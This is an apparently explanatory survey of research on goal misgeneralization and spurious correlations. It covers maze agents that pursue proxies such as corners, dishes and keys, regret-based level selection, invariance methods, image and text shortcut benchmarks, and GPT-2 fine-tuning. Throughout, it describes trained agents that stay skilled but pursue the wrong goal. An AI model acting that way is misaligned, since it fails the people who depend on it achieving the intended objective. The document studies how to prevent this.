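| World | Earns reward | Proxy | Ordinary levels | Distinguishing levels | Share needed with random sampling |
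|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheese in the Corner | Cheese | Top left corner | Cheese in the corner | Cheese anywhere | About 10% |
| Cheese on a Dish | Cheese | Dish | Cheese and dish together | Cheese and dish placed separately | About 1% |
| Keys and Chests | Opening chests | Collecting keys | 3 keys, 10 chests | 10 keys, 3 chests | About 10% |

In Keys and Chests, opening a chest uses up a key. When keys are scarce, it makes sense to collect every key. But with ten keys and three chests, a mouse that goes after all the keys makes long detours and opens the chests later than it could.

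The researchers varied α from 0.00001 to 0.1, with 0 and 1 for comparison, and tested the agents on distinguishing levels. Their "domain randomization" is ordinary random sampling. Each training cycle uses a fresh batch of levels, with a share α drawn from the distinguishing generator. When α was below the shares in the table, the agents got little of the intended reward on distinguishing levels. They still did well on ordinary levels and scored highly on the proxy, so they were still skilled but pursued the wrong goal.

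These agents met far more counterexamples than the survival bound requires. In the two cheese worlds, training lasted 200 million steps, with 256 copies of the game each running for 128 steps per cycle. If each copy got one new level per cycle, an agent met about 1.6 million levels. At a share of 1%, about 16,000 of those were distinguishing, which was not enough to separate the goal from the proxy in Cheese in the Corner. A learner that drops a proxy after one counterexample would have ruled out a thousand proxies after about 1,150 levels at the same share.

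Longer training can partly make up for a small share. In Cheese on a Dish, agents trained with α at 0.001 gradually stopped following the dish when training continued past 200 million steps. At smaller shares, agents trained on randomly sampled levels still did much worse after 1.5 billion steps than agents trained with most of the methods that select levels. Abdel Sadek and colleagues consider the improvement consistent with their theorem, since longer training should make ε smaller.

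But the experiment doesn't show whether the share of counterexamples matters or only their number. By the same estimate as before, 1.5 billion steps at a share of 0.0001 include about 1,200 distinguishing levels. An agent with a share of 0.001 has already seen more than that after 200 million steps, when it is still following the dish. If only the number matters, the agents with smaller shares hadn't trained for long enough.

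### More prominent proxies need larger shares

The 1% figure for Cheese on a Dish depended on how the researchers presented the dish. The agent sees the maze as a stack of grids, each marking the positions of one kind of thing. The researchers used one grid for the cheese but six identical grids for the dish, to bias the agent towards the proxy. With only one dish grid, even random sampling was fairly robust at small values of α. Adding copies made random sampling much more likely to produce agents that went for the dish.

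A correlate that shows up in more of the input seems easier to learn, so the training levels have to contain more evidence against it. The counting argument doesn't account for this effect. By that argument, the copies should make no difference, because they always agree with one another and so add no new proxy for a designer to rule out. Real-world correlates may be just as redundant. A kitchen, for instance, differs from a bedroom in its floor, furniture, lighting and sounds.

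The features that Brown and Young tested also varied in prominence. Their agents generally favoured shape over colour, and responded most to a cross shape and least to black. Features of an early goal kept some influence after the agents were trained on a different goal. If the two goals shared a feature, the agents learned less about what was new in the second. A designer may therefore need more distinguishing levels to remove a striking proxy, or one the agent learned early, than a faint one.

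### Selecting levels by regret

A designer who doesn't know the proxy cannot manually raise the share of levels that distinguish it from the goal. Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested methods that raise this share automatically by training more on levels with high regret. A policy's regret on a level is the best reward any policy could get there minus the reward this policy gets. If the best reward is 1 and the agent gets 0.3, its regret is 0.7. An agent that competently follows a proxy has almost no regret on ordinary levels and high regret on distinguishing ones, so high regret identifies the distinguishing levels without anyone naming the proxy.

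In the ideal version, an adversary picks the mix of levels on which the agent's expected regret is highest. The agent is trained to make this worst case, called the minimax expected regret objective, as small as possible. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove in their second theorem that any policy within ε of the minimum also comes within ε of the best possible average reward in deployment, whatever the mix of levels there. This follows because the agent in their model can see the whole level, so some policy is optimal on every level and the minimum is zero. A policy within ε of the minimum therefore has an expected regret of at most ε on every mix of levels, including the deployment mix.

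This guarantee doesn't depend on the share α, because the ideal adversary can pick any level in the space, including levels the training generator never produces. If the adversary only comes within δ of the highest regret, the guarantee weakens to ε + δ.

It also weakens when the agent cannot see everything. Suppose the cheese is behind one of two identical doors, so any policy must sometimes pick the wrong one. If this makes an expected regret of 0.5 unavoidable in the worst case, training puts no pressure on the agent to correct a proxy that causes an expected regret of only 0.4 elsewhere. Abdel Sadek and colleagues suggest that a refined version of the objective could fix this.

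Selecting levels by low reward instead of high regret doesn't work, because the lowest rewards come from levels that are impossible to solve. Those levels have zero regret, since even the best policy fails on them. When the researchers tried selecting by low reward in Cheese in the Corner, typically about 80% of the stored levels had cheese that the mouse could not reach, compared with about 18% of ordinary levels. The resulting agents did badly even on ordinary levels.

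### How rare levels become common

The simpler of the two selection methods, prioritized level replay, keeps a store of 4,096 levels. In some cycles, the program draws new levels, lets the agent play them, estimates the agent's regret on each, and keeps the levels where the estimate is highest. In other cycles, it trains the agent on levels from the store and updates the estimates.

For example, suppose the mouse always heads for the corner and the program has drawn 100,000 levels, 1% of which have cheese elsewhere. If all 1,000 of these levels have higher estimated regret than the rest, they all stay in the store and make up about a quarter of it. They then make up roughly 24% of the mouse's training instead of 1%. Once the mouse has learned to go to the cheese, its regret on these levels falls and other levels can replace them.

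The other method, ACCEL, also makes altered copies of stored levels, with 12 small random edits to each, such as adding a wall or moving the mouse's starting point. In the main experiments, no edit could turn an ordinary level into a distinguishing one. But once ACCEL had found a distinguishing level, it could make more by editing copies of it, without relying on the generator.

In nearly every case, both methods trained on a larger share of distinguishing levels than the generator supplied. In Cheese in the Corner, random sampling failed when 1% of the generated levels were distinguishing, but all the selection methods produced agents that went to the cheese. ACCEL with exact values for the best possible reward worked in all three worlds at every positive share tested, down to one level in 100,000. The selection methods took about twice as long to run as random sampling, because the agent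 also had to play levels that the program assessed but did not train it on.

For Cheese in the Corner, the researchers tested agents in one maze with the cheese in each of 122 positions. Better methods and larger shares of distinguishing levels produced agents that succeeded with the cheese in more positions, but some agents still failed at certain positions. In another test, all the distinguishing levels in training had cheese in a limited region around the corner. Random sampling failed for every size of region, while the selection methods sometimes produced agents that found cheese anywhere in the maze.

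### When the regret estimate is wrong

A program computed the exact values by solving each level, which was possible only because the researchers knew the rules and the worlds were tiny. In Keys and Chests, it had to compare 21,600 orders of collecting keys and chests for each level. *Dreaming in Code for Curriculum Learning in Open-Ended Worlds* (2026) describes exact regret as intractable in complex environments because it requires the optimal policy.

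A practical method has to estimate the best possible reward. Abdel Sadek and colleagues' general-purpose method used the highest reward the agent had ever got on a level, and estimated regret by subtracting the agent's current average. This estimate is too low if the agent has never done well on that level. For example, if a mouse could open three chests but has never opened more than one, and still opens one on average, its estimated regret is zero even though it is missing two thirds of the chests.

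This is probably what happened in Keys and Chests. Chests are scarce in its distinguishing levels, so the mouse rarely gets a high reward by luck, and the estimates stayed too low. Selecting levels by these estimates did not raise the share of distinguishing levels, and ACCEL did worse than random sampling. Copying levels hurt ACCEL because it filled the store with variations on the wrong ones.

The same weakness would affect a CoinRun agent that never reached a displaced coin. Another method selects levels by learnability, p(1 − p), where p is the agent's success rate on the level. According to *Dreaming in Code*, this often improves skill more than selecting by the usual regret estimates. But learnability is zero when p is zero, so this method also overlooks levels where the agent always misses the coin. Abdel Sadek and colleagues know of no study that tests learnability against goal misgeneralization.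 Researchers are still developing better regret estimates, for example in *Improving Regret Approximation for Unsupervised Dynamic Environment Generation* (2026).

### When the share is zero

Agents trained by all of the main methods followed the proxy when the generator never produced a distinguishing level (α = 0), because there were none to replay and edits that preserve the kind of level could not create any. Abdel Sadek and colleagues also tried a version of ACCEL whose edits could move the cheese, move the dish, or swap the numbers of keys and chests. This version prevented misgeneralization even at α = 0, with either way of estimating regret.

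However, the editing program must be able to move the cheese, even if the designer doesn't suspect that the corner is a proxy. If every piece of cheese is yellow and no edit changes its colour, α stays at zero for "go to the yellow thing" however well the method estimates regret. The method also relies on correct rewards in the edited levels.

Armstrong and colleagues trained an agent with the coin always on the right, then let it explore 50 levels with randomly placed coins and no rewards. Their algorithm compared these levels with the training levels and produced two candidate reward functions, one for reaching the coin and one for reaching the right-hand end. A person can then choose between them by looking at an example image for each. After further training on the chosen reward, the agent got the coin in 71.70% of test levels, up from 59.13%. The method reduces the need for rewards in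 levels that separate the two goals, but it still needs those levels. The algorithm is proprietary, and this test involved one game and two candidate goals, so how well it would work with hundreds of candidates is unknown.

### Dividing the levels among many proxies

None of these experiments varied several proxies separately, so we can only infer what their results imply for many features. Suppose that, for each proxy, a share s of the training levels must distinguish it from the goal, with s between 1% and 10% as in the three mazes. The total share needed then depends on whether the same level can distinguish several proxies from the goal.

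In the favourable case, one level can provide evidence against many proxies at once. Suppose the designer sets aside 10% of levels and makes every correlated feature point away from the coin in them. Each single-feature proxy then disagrees with the coin in 10% of all levels. If the program instead sets two-valued features at random in the levels set aside, each feature still agrees with the coin about half the time, so the designer has to set aside 20% of levels to get the same rate of disagreement. Neither percentage depends on the number of features.

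In the unfavourable case, each proxy needs its own levels. This could happen if a designer collects special levels for each known problem, or if changing two features at once makes the task impossible. If each proxy needs a share s of the training levels, p proxies then need a share of p × s.

| Proxies | Separate levels, 1% each | Separate levels, 10% each | Shared levels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 10% | 1% to 10% |
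| 10 | 10% | 100% | 1% to 10% |
| 100 | 100% | Impossible | 1% to 10% |
| 1,000 | Impossible | Impossible | 1% to 10% |

If each level breaks only one proxy's correlation with the goal, at most 10 proxies can each have their correlation broken in 10% of levels, and at most 100 can in 1% of levels. Adding levels doesn't raise these limits, because a set twice as large needs twice as many levels of each kind to keep the same shares. If each level instead breaks m of the p correlations, each correlation is broken in m/p of the levels on average. With a thousand proxies, a typical level would have to break 10 correlations for each to be broken in 1% of levels, and 100 for each to be broken in 10%.

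This limit is stricter than the survival bound, under which about 11,500 levels were enough for a thousand features changed one at a time. Each feature was then changed in only 0.1% of levels, a smaller share than any that worked with random sampling in the standard training runs on the three mazes. But longer training would relax the limit if an agent needs a certain number of counterexamples rather than a certain share, which the results from Cheese on a Dish don't rule out.

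Levels that each break only one correlation can also fail to rule out a policy that combines several proxies. Suppose the coin is usually yellow, next to a wall and at the right-hand end, and each distinguishing level changes just one of these features. A policy that goes to whatever has at least two of them would get the coin every time. Some levels would distinguish each single-feature proxy from the goal, but none would distinguish this combination, so its α would be zero. Levels that break several correlations at once are therefore valuable even when there is plenty of room for separate ones.

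Training only on levels that distinguish the goal from the proxy can also hurt performance. In Keys and Chests, agents trained only on levels with ten keys and three chests did poorly on the ordinary levels, which they had not seen in training.

Selecting levels by regret might make a limited training budget go further by addressing the proxies in turn. Once an agent stops following one proxy, its regret falls on the levels that expose that proxy, and the store has room for levels that expose the next. Each of a hundred proxies could have a large share of the training levels for a while, though not all at once. If the agent went back to an earlier proxy, its regret would rise and the old levels would return. But the generator or the edits would still have to produce levels that distinguish each proxy from the goal, and the regret estimates for those levels would have to be high enough for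 them to be selected.

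## Experiments with several correlated features at once

The limits on separate and shared levels were calculated from experiments with one proxy each. A few researchers have put several correlated features into the same training data, and some have increased the number of features while keeping the rest of the problem fixed. Most of these experiments use classifiers or small linear models, because adding a feature to a table of numbers is easier than adding one to a game.

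### Adding spurious features to linear problems

*Linear unit-tests for invariance discovery* (Aubin, Słowik and colleagues, 2021) presents six small problems that test whether learning methods can ignore spurious features. By default, each problem has three environments with 10,000 examples each, and each example has five invariant and five spurious features. After training, the researchers shuffle the spurious features among the test examples, so a predictor that relies on them makes mistakes.

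There are three basic problems:

- In example 1, the task is to predict a number. The spurious features are consequences of that number, and the environments differ in how noisy the data are.
- Example 2 imitates the cows and camels. The background matches the animal 95%, 97% and 99% of the time in the three environments, but the animal's features are a hundred times fainter than the background's.
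- In example 3, the two classes differ slightly in their invariant features, in the same way everywhere. They usually differ much more in their spurious features, but each environment sets those differences at random.

Each problem also has a scrambled version, in which every input is a mixture of all ten features. Aubin and colleagues compared ordinary training with the practical version of IRM, gradient alignment, and AND-mask. Gradient alignment penalizes a model if different environments would push it in different directions. AND-mask changes the model only in directions that most environments would push it. To find the best achievable result, the researchers also trained a model on data with the spurious features already shuffled. The table gives errors averaged over the three environments.

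| Problem | Ordinary training | IRM | Gradient alignment | AND-mask | Best achievable |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Example 1 (squared error) | 13.4 | 11.2 | 17.5 | 10.6 | 10.4 |
| Example 1, scrambled | 13.3 | 11.1 | 17.7 | 11.2 | 10.5 |
| Example 2 (% wrong) | 42 | 45 | 45 | 44 | 0 |
| Example 2, scrambled | 45 | 45 | 45 | 45 | 0 |
| Example 3 (% wrong) | 48 | 49 | 47 | 34 | 0 |
| Example 3, scrambled | 48 | 49 | 48 | 47 | 0 |

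On the shuffled data of example 2, a classifier that used only the background would be wrong about 45% of the time, and the trained classifiers had almost exactly that error rate. Their training data included counterexamples, because the background was misleading in an average of 3% of it. But a classifier needs very large weights to use such faint animal features, and gradient descent has difficulty reaching those weights.

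Aubin and colleagues varied the number of environments from two to ten. With about six environments, IRM and AND-mask came close to the best achievable result on example 3. This matches the d + 1 environments that the proofs require for five spurious features. IRM did equally well on the scrambled version, but AND-mask failed. On example 2, extra environments helped gradient alignment greatly, but only when the features were unscrambled.

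With three environments, every method got worse on example 3 as the number of spurious features grew. On example 1, however, extra spurious features didn't harm IRM or AND-mask. In example 1, a single quantity, the amount of noise, controls the reliability of all the spurious features, so adding another feature doesn't add another way for the environments to differ. In example 3, each environment sets each spurious feature separately. This probably explains the different results. If it does, a designer should count the independent causes behind the correlated features, which may be far fewer than the features themselves.

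In *Disentangling Spurious Correlations*, Grunenwald, Crabbé and colleagues (2026) used a similar linear set-up with text. They trained linear classifiers on the 768 numbers that a fixed language model produces for each text. They created shortcuts in three ways: inserting words that depended on the correct label, inserting words that depended on a hidden factor behind the label, and selecting texts in which some existing feature matched the label. They applied each method to book reviews, news articles and film plots, with two training environments that differed in how reliable the shortcut was.

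When Grunenwald and colleagues reversed the shortcut at test time, IRM beat ordinary training in all nine cases, by 7 to 58 percentage points. On film plots with inserted label words, for instance, accuracy was 73% with IRM and 15% with ordinary training. IRM did 2 to 12 points worse than ordinary training on data that resembled the training data, where the shortcut still worked. These results are much better than those for examples 2 and 3, but the experiment planted only one shortcut at a time. By the d + 1 rule, two environments are enough for a single spurious direction, so the results are weak evidence of how well IRM would handle texts with ten shortcuts.

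### Removing one shortcut at a time

Li, Evtimov and colleagues found in *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma* that removing one known shortcut can make a classifier rely more on the shortcuts that remain. They built the UrbanCars image dataset by pasting a car and another object onto a background. The task is to tell city cars, such as sedans and hatchbacks, from country cars, such as trucks and vans. The background and the object, such as a fire hydrant or a cow, each match the type of car in 95% of training images. The two vary independently, so both match in 90.25% of images, only one matches in 9.5%, and neither matches in 0.25%.

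Several methods designed to remove shortcuts made models rely less on either the background or the object but more on the other. This could happen if the car, the background and the object carry equal weight in a model's decision. When only the object is misleading, the car and the background outweigh it. If training removes the background's weight, a misleading object ties with the car, so it causes more mistakes although its own weight hasn't changed. Li and colleagues' measure would count this as greater reliance on the object, because it uses images in which only the object is misleading.

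They also found a shortcut in ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs in 1,000 categories. Many of its training photographs of cardboard cartons have a Chinese watermark, apparently from carton factories. When the researchers put a similar watermark on all the test images, the accuracy of a standard network fell from 76.1% to 49.4%, while its accuracy on cartons rose by 40 points. Across the models they tested, overall accuracy fell by an average of 10.7 points.

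Larger models and training sets reduced the problem but didn't remove it. Models trained on 400 million to 2 billion web images were still 12 to 16 points more accurate on cartons when the watermark appeared, and the researchers found watermarked carton pictures in that web data too. A network trained on images with altered textures, so that it would rely less on texture, gained 52 points on cartons with the watermark, compared with 40 for the standard network. But its overall accuracy fell less than the standard network's, so which of the two relied more on the watermark depends on the measure.

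Li and colleagues' own method handles several shortcuts at once, using one kind of image alteration for each. It avoided the trade-off in their tests, but someone has to identify every shortcut, such as a watermark, and devise an alteration for it, so this work grows in proportion to the number of shortcuts.

Removing a single correlate can still help. In *Observational Overfitting in Reinforcement Learning*, Song, Jiang and colleagues (2019) trained agents on 47 levels of the video game Sonic the Hedgehog, in which moving right earns reward. The agents responded to the timer and scoreboard, which correlate with progress through a level. An agent that could see only the scoreboard reached the full training score of 5,000. Blacking out the scoreboard during training raised scores on unseen levels from 1,052 to 1,141 for one network and from 1,130 to 1,250 for another. Most of the gap between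 training and unseen levels remained, and the agents also responded to clouds and background textures, which move backwards as the character advances.

### When many weak correlates agree

The UrbanCars percentages suggest another problem with having many correlates. Suppose a level has several features that each point to the coin 95% of the time, independently of one another, and a proxy follows the direction most of them indicate. Each feature points the wrong way in 5% of levels, but the majority does so much less often.

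| Independent features | Levels where the majority misleads |
|---|---|
| 1 | 5% |
| 3 | 0.7% |
| 5 | 0.1% |
| 9 | 0.003% |

These percentages are the distinguishing share, α, for the majority proxy. In the three small mazes, agents trained on randomly sampled levels stopped following a proxy only once its share reached about 1% to 10%. The share for each feature alone is within that range, but the share for a majority of three features is below it. A designer who checked the features one by one would find plenty of counterexamples to each and could easily overlook how few there are to the majority proxy.

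To raise the share of levels in which the majority of features misleads, the designer has to weaken each correlation. With nine features that each point to the coin 80% of the time, the majority misleads in 2% of levels. With 99 features, each can point to the coin only 60% of the time if the share is to stay at 2%. For p features, each one's reliability has to be within about 1/√p of one half, so with 10,000 features it can be at most about 51%. The designer therefore has to randomize each feature more thoroughly as their number grows, but doesn't need to add special levels for each one.

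This calculation assumes that the features vary independently and that the agent can combine all of them. Real correlates often fail together. For example, a robot that leaves the kitchen no longer detects the sink, the tiles or the smell of food. The majority is then wrong more often than the table suggests, and the correlations are easier to break.

### Which features a network picks up

A network rarely uses every feature that would work. The maze agent that Langosco and colleagues trained on yellow lines chose the yellow gem over the red line in 89% of 102 tests. It seemed to select its target by colour, but later experiments suggest a more specific explanation.

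Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023), in *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, found that line-shaped objects were invisible to the agent about half the time, compared with about a fifth for gems, because the game shrinks each image from 512 to 64 pixels on a side. The original test was therefore not an even choice between colour and shape. They then redrew the objects, used only 5-by-5 mazes without dead ends, and trained over 1,000 agents. In the main experiment, most of 100 agents still preferred the yellow gem to the red line.

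When the researchers used a green line instead of a red one, many agents preferred the line. A computer image has separate red, green and blue channels, and yellow is red and green together. An agent can therefore find a yellow line using only the red channel or only the green channel. An agent that uses only the green channel can see a green line but not a red one. On plain black backgrounds, agents trained on the yellow line were split about evenly between preferring a red line and a green one, and many had no strong preference.

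The agents in each experiment differed only in their random seeds, which set the networks' initial weights and the training mazes, so an agent's preference for one channel over the other was largely due to chance. This channel preference explained much of the apparent preference between colour and shape, with an R² of 0.56 in a regression across agents. Some of the remaining variation came from agents that seem to have learned something about shape.

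A person listing the features of this maze would count "yellow" as one feature, but the network could use at least two separate parts of it. The number of correlated features therefore depends partly on how the agent perceives the world, and a designer can't find it just by counting the properties that people have words for. Ramanauskas and Şimşek also trained 512 agents to reach a white line, which appears in all three channels. Only one of them was highly capable and also strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line. A designer who tested even a hundred of these agents would probably have missed this behaviour.

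Brown and Young compared more features in their sequential training experiments, using 12 training objects that combined three colours with four shapes. They tested each agent on all 276 pairs of 24 objects, including some with a colour or shape that had never been a goal. The agents' choices were strange but consistent. The researchers scored every object using three quarters of an agent's choices, and the scores correctly predicted its preference in about 90% of the remaining pairs that weren't close to a tie.

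They also modelled how training creates these preferences. Each feature has a strength, and an object's value is the sum of its features' values. Training raises the goal object's value to a fixed level, and this value is divided among the features roughly in proportion to their strengths. In the fitted model, a cross shape has a strength of 8.9 and red has 4.5. If an agent starts with no preferences and trains on a red cross, a black cross has about 69% of the red cross's value in the model, and a red ring has about 25%.

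Most of the agents' preferences fitted this additive pattern. Predicting them from one value per feature gave about 88% of the improvement over random prediction that using one value per object gave, with 10 numbers per agent instead of 24. This is encouraging for the counting arguments, because it suggests the networks mostly learned weighted sums of features, and there are far fewer plausible weighted sums than arbitrary rules. But the evidence comes from one kind of network, with one training run per sequence of goals, and the training never rewarded the agents for attending to combinations of features.

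Agents whose goals had included a greater variety of features over the course of training went on to pursue more kinds of object. For example, an agent trained first on a blue diamond and then on a red cross still valued blue things and diamonds. Changing the goal's appearance in stages may therefore teach an agent to like each version rather than to ignore appearance. Mixing the versions from the start might work better, but Brown and Young didn't test this.

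### How hard the goal is to detect

If a network relies more on features that are easier to detect, the amount of evidence it needs should depend on how hard the goal is to detect compared with the proxy. Cruz, Pona and colleagues (2023), in *Reinforcement Learning Fine-tuning of Language Models is Biased Towards More Extractable Features*, measured this with GPT-2, a small language model. They rewarded the model for continuing a film review positively if the prompt contained a target feature, and negatively otherwise. In one task, the target was a rating above 6 out of 10, and the spurious feature was the word "review" before the rating.

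To measure how easily the model could detect a feature, the researchers trained a simple classifier to recognize the feature from the model's internal activity. A feature was easier to extract if the classifier and its corrections took fewer bits to describe. The researchers then varied the share of training prompts that contained the spurious feature without the target. This share corresponds to α because these prompts are counterexamples to the spurious feature.

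The model needed no counterexamples for the targets that were easiest to extract. As extraction got harder, the share of counterexamples needed for high reward on such prompts rose to 1% in a task involving the words "film" and "movie", 5% in the rating task, and 50% in a space-counting task. If each counterexample addressed only one spurious feature and each feature required 50%, the training data could cover only two features. At 50%, the model in the space-counting task also did much worse on prompts that contained both features, apparently because it had learned to write negative text regardless of the prompt.

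Grunenwald and colleagues found a similar effect in short biographies of people in different professions. For pairs of professions such as physician and nurse, they resampled the biographies so that gender predicted profession 80% of the time in one environment and 99% in the other. When they reversed the correlation, ordinary classifiers were right 58% of the time for the five pairs that differed most in meaning, but only 28% for the five most similar pairs. Gender had predicted profession equally well in both groups, but it was more useful where the professions were hard to tell apart.

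The required share depends so much on the goal that the number of correlated features alone cannot determine it. Ten conspicuous shortcuts to a subtle goal could take more evidence to remove than a thousand faint correlates of an obvious goal. Cruz and colleagues studied only one spurious feature at a time, so they didn't measure how these requirements combine when there are several.

### Whether every combination has to appear

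Training on every combination of features would be impractical, so it matters whether networks can handle combinations they haven't seen. Lynch, Dovonon and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Spawrious* with computer-generated photographs of four dog breeds. In part of their benchmark, the dogs appear on four backgrounds, which makes 16 combinations. They trained a classifier on eight of these and tested it on the other eight.

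The combinations missing from training form a pattern. In one version, bulldogs and dachshunds appear on dirt and in jungle during training, while labradors and corgis appear in snow and on beaches. The two pairs of breeds swap backgrounds for the test. A classifier that used the background to choose a pair of breeds, and the dog's appearance only to choose within that pair, would classify every training image correctly but get every test image wrong, whereas random guessing would be right 25% of the time.

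| Version | Combinations seen | Accuracy on the rest, ordinary training | Accuracy on the rest, best of six methods |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 8 of 16 | 73% | 83% |
| Medium | 8 of 16 | 51% | 60% |
| Hard | 8 of 16 | 47% | 58% |

The classifiers evidently used both the dog and the background. The three versions differ only in which breeds go with which backgrounds, and the researchers have no theory of why some pairings are harder. The classifiers saw the same share of combinations in training each time, so that share is a poor guide to their accuracy on the rest. IRM did slightly better than ordinary training on the easy version but worse on the other two. This isn't surprising, because the background narrowed the choice to the same two breeds in both training environments, so IRM had no variation in that correlation to detect.

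The simulated robot that practised 16 of 64 tasks did much better on new combinations. Its training tasks covered every pair of choices equally often, so the container gave no information about the object. In the dog photographs, by contrast, the background always ruled out two of the four breeds.

These results suggest that training data should pair each value of the goal with each value of every other feature, but can omit most larger combinations. For dog breeds and backgrounds, this means all 16 pairs. The same number of images, if well chosen, can show every breed with every value of four other features that have four values each, out of 1,024 possible combinations. The comparison between the dog and robot experiments is only suggestive, because one used a classifier and the other used a robot that received its goal in an instruction.

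Training on three of the four combinations is not always enough either. Cruz and colleagues' training prompts contained both features, neither, or the spurious feature alone (the counterexamples), but never the target alone. A model that had learned to follow the target would have done well on target-only prompts. In the rating task, the model did better on those prompts as the number of counterexamples grew. In most of the tasks with hard targets, it learned to handle the counterexamples but didn't reliably handle target-only prompts. The researchers suggest that it may have learned a separate response to each kind of prompt, or may have relied on the wrong feature. So a model can stop losing reward on training counterexamples without having learned the intended goal.

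### More features and more levels

No experiment appears to vary both the number of correlated features and the number of levels for an agent that pursues a goal over many steps. Song and colleagues came closest. In their simplified problems, the agent receives its true situation, encoded the same way in every level, and a copy scrambled differently in each. The copy is as useful as the original within a single level, but what the agent learned about it is useless in a new one.

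For a linear agent that takes only one action, they derived an exact formula for the expected error. Let n be the number of values that describe the true situation, p the number of values in the scrambled copy, and m the number of training levels, with m at most p/n. The formula has two parts. The first, after simplification, is

n(1 + mn/p) / (2(m + 1)²).

An agent that starts with all its weights at zero has only this error. After m levels, it has learned to take m/(m + 1) of its response from the reliable values, which is half after one level and 90% after nine. Since mn/p is at most 1, adding more scrambled values barely changes the error, and the number of levels needed hardly depends on p.

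The second part comes from random initial weights with standard deviation ψ:

(ψ²n²/2) × (m + 2 − m²n/p) / (m + 1).

Gradient descent changes the weights only in directions that occur in the training levels, and each level contains n of the p directions. The weights in the other directions keep their initial random values and disturb the agent's actions in new levels. Removing nearly all of this error takes p/n levels, so with n = 10 it takes 100 levels if p is 1,000 and 200 if p is 2,000. With p = 1,000 and ψ = 1, this part of the error is 50 after 10 levels, 26 after 50, and about 1 after 100. An agent that did nothing would have a total error of 5.

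The required number of levels can therefore grow in proportion to the number of correlated features or stay almost constant, depending on the agent's initial weights. The levels, features and learning rule are the same in both cases. The formula also assumes that the scrambled copies in different levels don't overlap, which makes each level as informative as possible.

When the linear agents acted over many steps, Song and colleagues had to measure the generalization gap by experiment. It grew roughly with the square root of the number of scrambled values, so quadrupling the values roughly doubled the gap. If the gap also shrank with the square root of the number of levels, as in the usual bounds, the number of levels would have to grow in proportion to the number of features to keep the gap constant. They didn't test this combination. Adding layers or making them wider reduced the gap, even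 though a stack of linear layers can't represent anything that a single layer can't.

Song and colleagues also tested how many levels a network could memorize when given only the scrambled copy. On a simple control task, a small image network could memorize 30 levels but not 50. A deeper one could memorize two but not five, and the deepest couldn't memorize even two. A network that can't memorize all its training levels has to use the reliable values if they are in its input. This may be why larger networks needed fewer levels in CoinRun.

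Larger networks don't always have this advantage. For a bachelor's thesis, *When Do Deep Ensembles Improve Robustness to Spurious Correlations?*, Hidayat (2026) placed handwritten digits on photographs, with a separate set of photographs for each digit. The photograph always identified the digit in training, so there were no counterexamples. At test time, Hidayat swapped the sets between digits. A small network got 38% of the test digits right with four photographs per digit, 71% with eight, and over 90% with 32 or more. Two larger networks got only 13% and 27% with eight photographs per digit, perhaps because they could memorize more of them.

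More variety therefore helped even though α was zero, because it made the shortcut harder to learn than the digits. More levels could similarly help a CoinRun agent that recognizes levels by their backgrounds, but would not help one that runs to the right, since "go right" is as simple a rule in ten million levels as in ten.

The missing experiment looks feasible. An agent in Ramanauskas and Şimşek's simplified maze takes about 40 minutes to train on one graphics processor. Combining five different numbers of correlated features with five different numbers of levels, and training 100 random seeds for each combination, would take roughly 1,700 processor-hours if the extra features didn't slow training. Researchers would have to give the goal object many more properties than a colour and a shape, and test the trained agents on objects that have only some of those properties.

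## Evidence from text, image and robot data

In most of the experiments so far, researchers planted the correlated features or at least chose which ones to vary. Researchers who work with film reviews or real kitchens don't control the features in this way, so they either try to remove correlations from the data or collect data from so many sources that few correlations hold in all of them.

### Balancing single words

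Gardner, Merrill and colleagues (2021), in *Competency Problems*, proposed a strict standard for data on language understanding, under which no single word should carry any information about the correct label. Suppose the task is to tell whether a film review is positive. Most reviews that contain "amazing" are positive, but the word can also follow "not" or be sarcastic, and a competent reader allows for that. Gardner and colleagues therefore count every correlation between a single word and the label as spurious. If half of all reviews are positive, then half of the reviews that contain "amazing", or any other word, should be positive.

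Real datasets fall well short of this, because people choose or write the texts. Gardner and colleagues use a simple model of how that happens. A person draws a text from a perfectly balanced collection. If it contains a certain word and has a negative label, the person discards it with probability r and draws again. Among the texts with that word that end up in the dataset, the positive share is

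1/(2 − r).

If r is 0.1, the share is 52.6% instead of 50%. Collecting more texts in the same way doesn't bring it closer to 50%, just as adding more levels with the coin at the right-hand end doesn't weaken the correlation between the coin and that position. A larger dataset only makes the imbalance easier to detect. With two labels and a vocabulary of 28,000 words, the paper's statistical test would detect a share of 52.6% after about 8,900 occurrences of the word.

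They ran a version of this test on SNLI, a collection of sentence pairs labeled by whether the second sentence follows from the first, contradicts it, or does neither. A very large number of words failed the test. Some were obvious, such as "nobody", but "for" and "to" were also correlated with a label. The researchers then gave a trained language model single words as input. The model's probability for a label was 8 to 15 percentage points higher for the words most correlated with that label than for the words least correlated with it. Single words are very unnatural inputs, so this only roughly measures how the model treats them in a sentence.

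People can try to remove correlations between words and labels from a dataset by slightly editing its texts and relabelling them. Under strong assumptions about independence, Gardner and colleagues prove that the edits should change the label about half the time. In one set of edited yes-or-no questions, the label changed in 43% of edits for the typical word, and nearly all the single-word correlations disappeared. In a set of film reviews, every edit changed the label, and the edited reviews had about as many correlations as the originals, probably because a word that stays in a review when the label flips becomes correlated with the opposite label.

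Recruiting more writers also helps break correlations, but only those caused by habits that differ from person to person. A habit that all the writers share will produce the same correlation however many are recruited.

### Balancing combinations of words

A dataset that meets the single-word standard can still contain a shortcut. *On the Limitations of Dataset Balancing* (Schwartz and Stanovsky, 2022) gives an example with four training texts.

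| Text | Label |
|---|---|
| very good | positive |
| very bad | negative |
| not good | negative |
| not bad | positive |

Each of the four words appears once with each label, so no single word predicts the label. A learner that understands negation gets all four texts right, but so does one that memorizes the four word pairs. They differ on "not very good", where the memorizing learner recognizes "very good" and answers "positive". Given "good" alone, it can only guess, because the word matches none of the pairs it memorized.

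A designer could add "not very good" to the training data with a negative label. That balances "very good", but "not very good" now always has a negative label. Balancing it takes a longer positive text that contains it, such as "nobody could call this film not very good", which then needs balancing too. The process has to stop at the longest text in the dataset, which the designer can balance only by including it with both labels. The words then no longer predict the label. Schwartz and Stanovsky conclude that too little balancing leaves shortcuts, while a fully balanced dataset has nothing left to learn, and they don't know whether there is a useful level in between.

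The number of possible combinations also grows quickly with the number of words in each. A vocabulary of 28,000 words has about 392 million pairs and 3.7 trillion triples, most of which appear in no dataset.

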